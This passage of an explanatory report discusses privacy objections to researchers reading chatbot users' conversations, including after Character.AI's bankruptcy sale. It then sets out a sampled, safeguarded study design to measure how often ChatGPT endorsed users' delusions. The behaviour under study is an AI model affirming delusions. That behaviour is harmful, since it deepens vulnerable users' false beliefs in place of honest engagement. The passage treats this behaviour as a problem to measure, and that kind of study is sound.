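Researchers could not calculate a rate of harm from the repository, just as they cannot from a support group's reports. It might also contain duplicates, because a patient, her brother and her psychiatrist could each report the same episode, and removing identifying details would make the overlap harder to notice. The repository's staff could solve this by giving each case a code before deleting the names.

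### The privacy objection

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

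People wrote those messages to a character, often believing that nobody else would read them. Someone who described a sexual fantasy, an affair or a plan to die may feel as exposed when a university reads the messages as when a buyer does, and a researcher's good intentions do not change what that person agreed to. Removing names does little to protect someone whose story is recognisable, or the relatives and colleagues who appear in it.

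Giving researchers access also creates new risks. Every copy of the data can leak, and a court might order a university to hand over its copy. If users learn that outsiders may read their chats, some may stop telling the chatbot that they are suicidal, and so never see the helpline number or the advice to call a friend. Some users already believe that strangers are monitoring them, and researcher access would make that belief partly true.

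These objections are strong enough to rule out giving researchers copies of people's conversations without consent, even with the names removed. They are much weaker against releasing totals, or against using software that reads conversations where they are stored and releases only counts. Keeping researchers out also doesn't keep the conversations private, because developers' own systems scan them, lawyers have obtained millions of them, and a company can buy them at auction.

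Deleting the records of Character.AI's teenage users would protect their privacy but also destroy much of the evidence of how the app interacted with them. A court could order the company to keep those records under seal, for a limited time and for approved research only.

### A request that could work

A good application would ask a question that researchers can answer from conversations without a diagnosis. For example, it could ask what share of adult users in the EU had ChatGPT endorse a delusion at least once over three months, and whether that share differed between model versions. This would measure how ChatGPT behaves, not how many people it made ill.

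The team would not need everyone's data. It could ask for a random sample of one million adult accounts that were active in those months, with only these fields:

| Field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Random account code, used only for this project | To count people instead of messages |
| Text of both sides | To judge whether ChatGPT endorsed a delusion |
| Week, and position of each message in the conversation | To see whether replies got worse over time |
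| Model and system prompt version | To compare versions |
| Whether memory was on | To see whether earlier chats could have affected the reply |
| Whether ChatGPT searched the web | To report those conversations separately if the regulator excludes the rest |
| Language | To check the scoring in each language |

The application would exclude names, email addresses, payment details, precise locations, uploaded files and voice recordings. OpenAI would first fix a numbered list of eligible accounts, and the Irish regulator would then pick the random numbers, so that the company could not choose a flattering sample.

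An automated annotator would read the conversations inside a secure environment. At a true rate of 0.07%, an annotator with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would again flag about 10,600 people, of whom 630 would be real cases. If clinicians read the flagged exchanges of a random 2,000 of these people, they would expect to confirm about 119 cases. From that, they could estimate that roughly 520 to 740 of all the flagged users were real cases, which is precise enough to be useful. They would also have to read some conversations that scored just below the cut-off, to look for cases the annotator missed.

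The 2,000 readings would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each, so the budget should include psychological support for the clinicians. They would see only the relevant exchange and a few messages around it, after software had replaced names and places.

The secure environment could belong to OpenAI or to a third party. Using OpenAI's would avoid creating another copy of the conversations, but the company might be able to watch the analysis. Using a third party's would give the researchers more independence but would require moving very sensitive data. For this project, OpenAI's environment seems the better choice, provided that the regulator forbids the company from inspecting the team's work and has an independent technician check that the company complies.

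Other safeguards would belong in the application itself:

- Nobody could copy, photograph or download a conversation.
- A second person would check every table before it left the environment, and no table would show a group of fewer than 20 people.
- The team would publish no quotations and would promise not to try to identify anyone.
- OpenAI would announce the study in ChatGPT beforehand and let users opt out, and the team would report how many did.
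- If a reader found signs of continuing danger to someone, the team would pass the account code to OpenAI's safety staff under rules agreed in advance.
- OpenAI would delete the research sample after a fixed period.

The team should also assess the risks to users' data before it applies. OpenAI may need to do its own assessment. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), one is likely to be mandatory when a very large service identifies systemic risks.

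These safeguards make the results harder for others to check, a problem that Goanta and Iamnitchi expect with any highly sensitive data. The team could publish its code and its annotator's instructions, and report how the annotator performs on the public excerpts in *DelusionEval*. Before the sample is deleted, a second vetted team should rerun the analysis and have its own clinicians read a fresh set of conversations.
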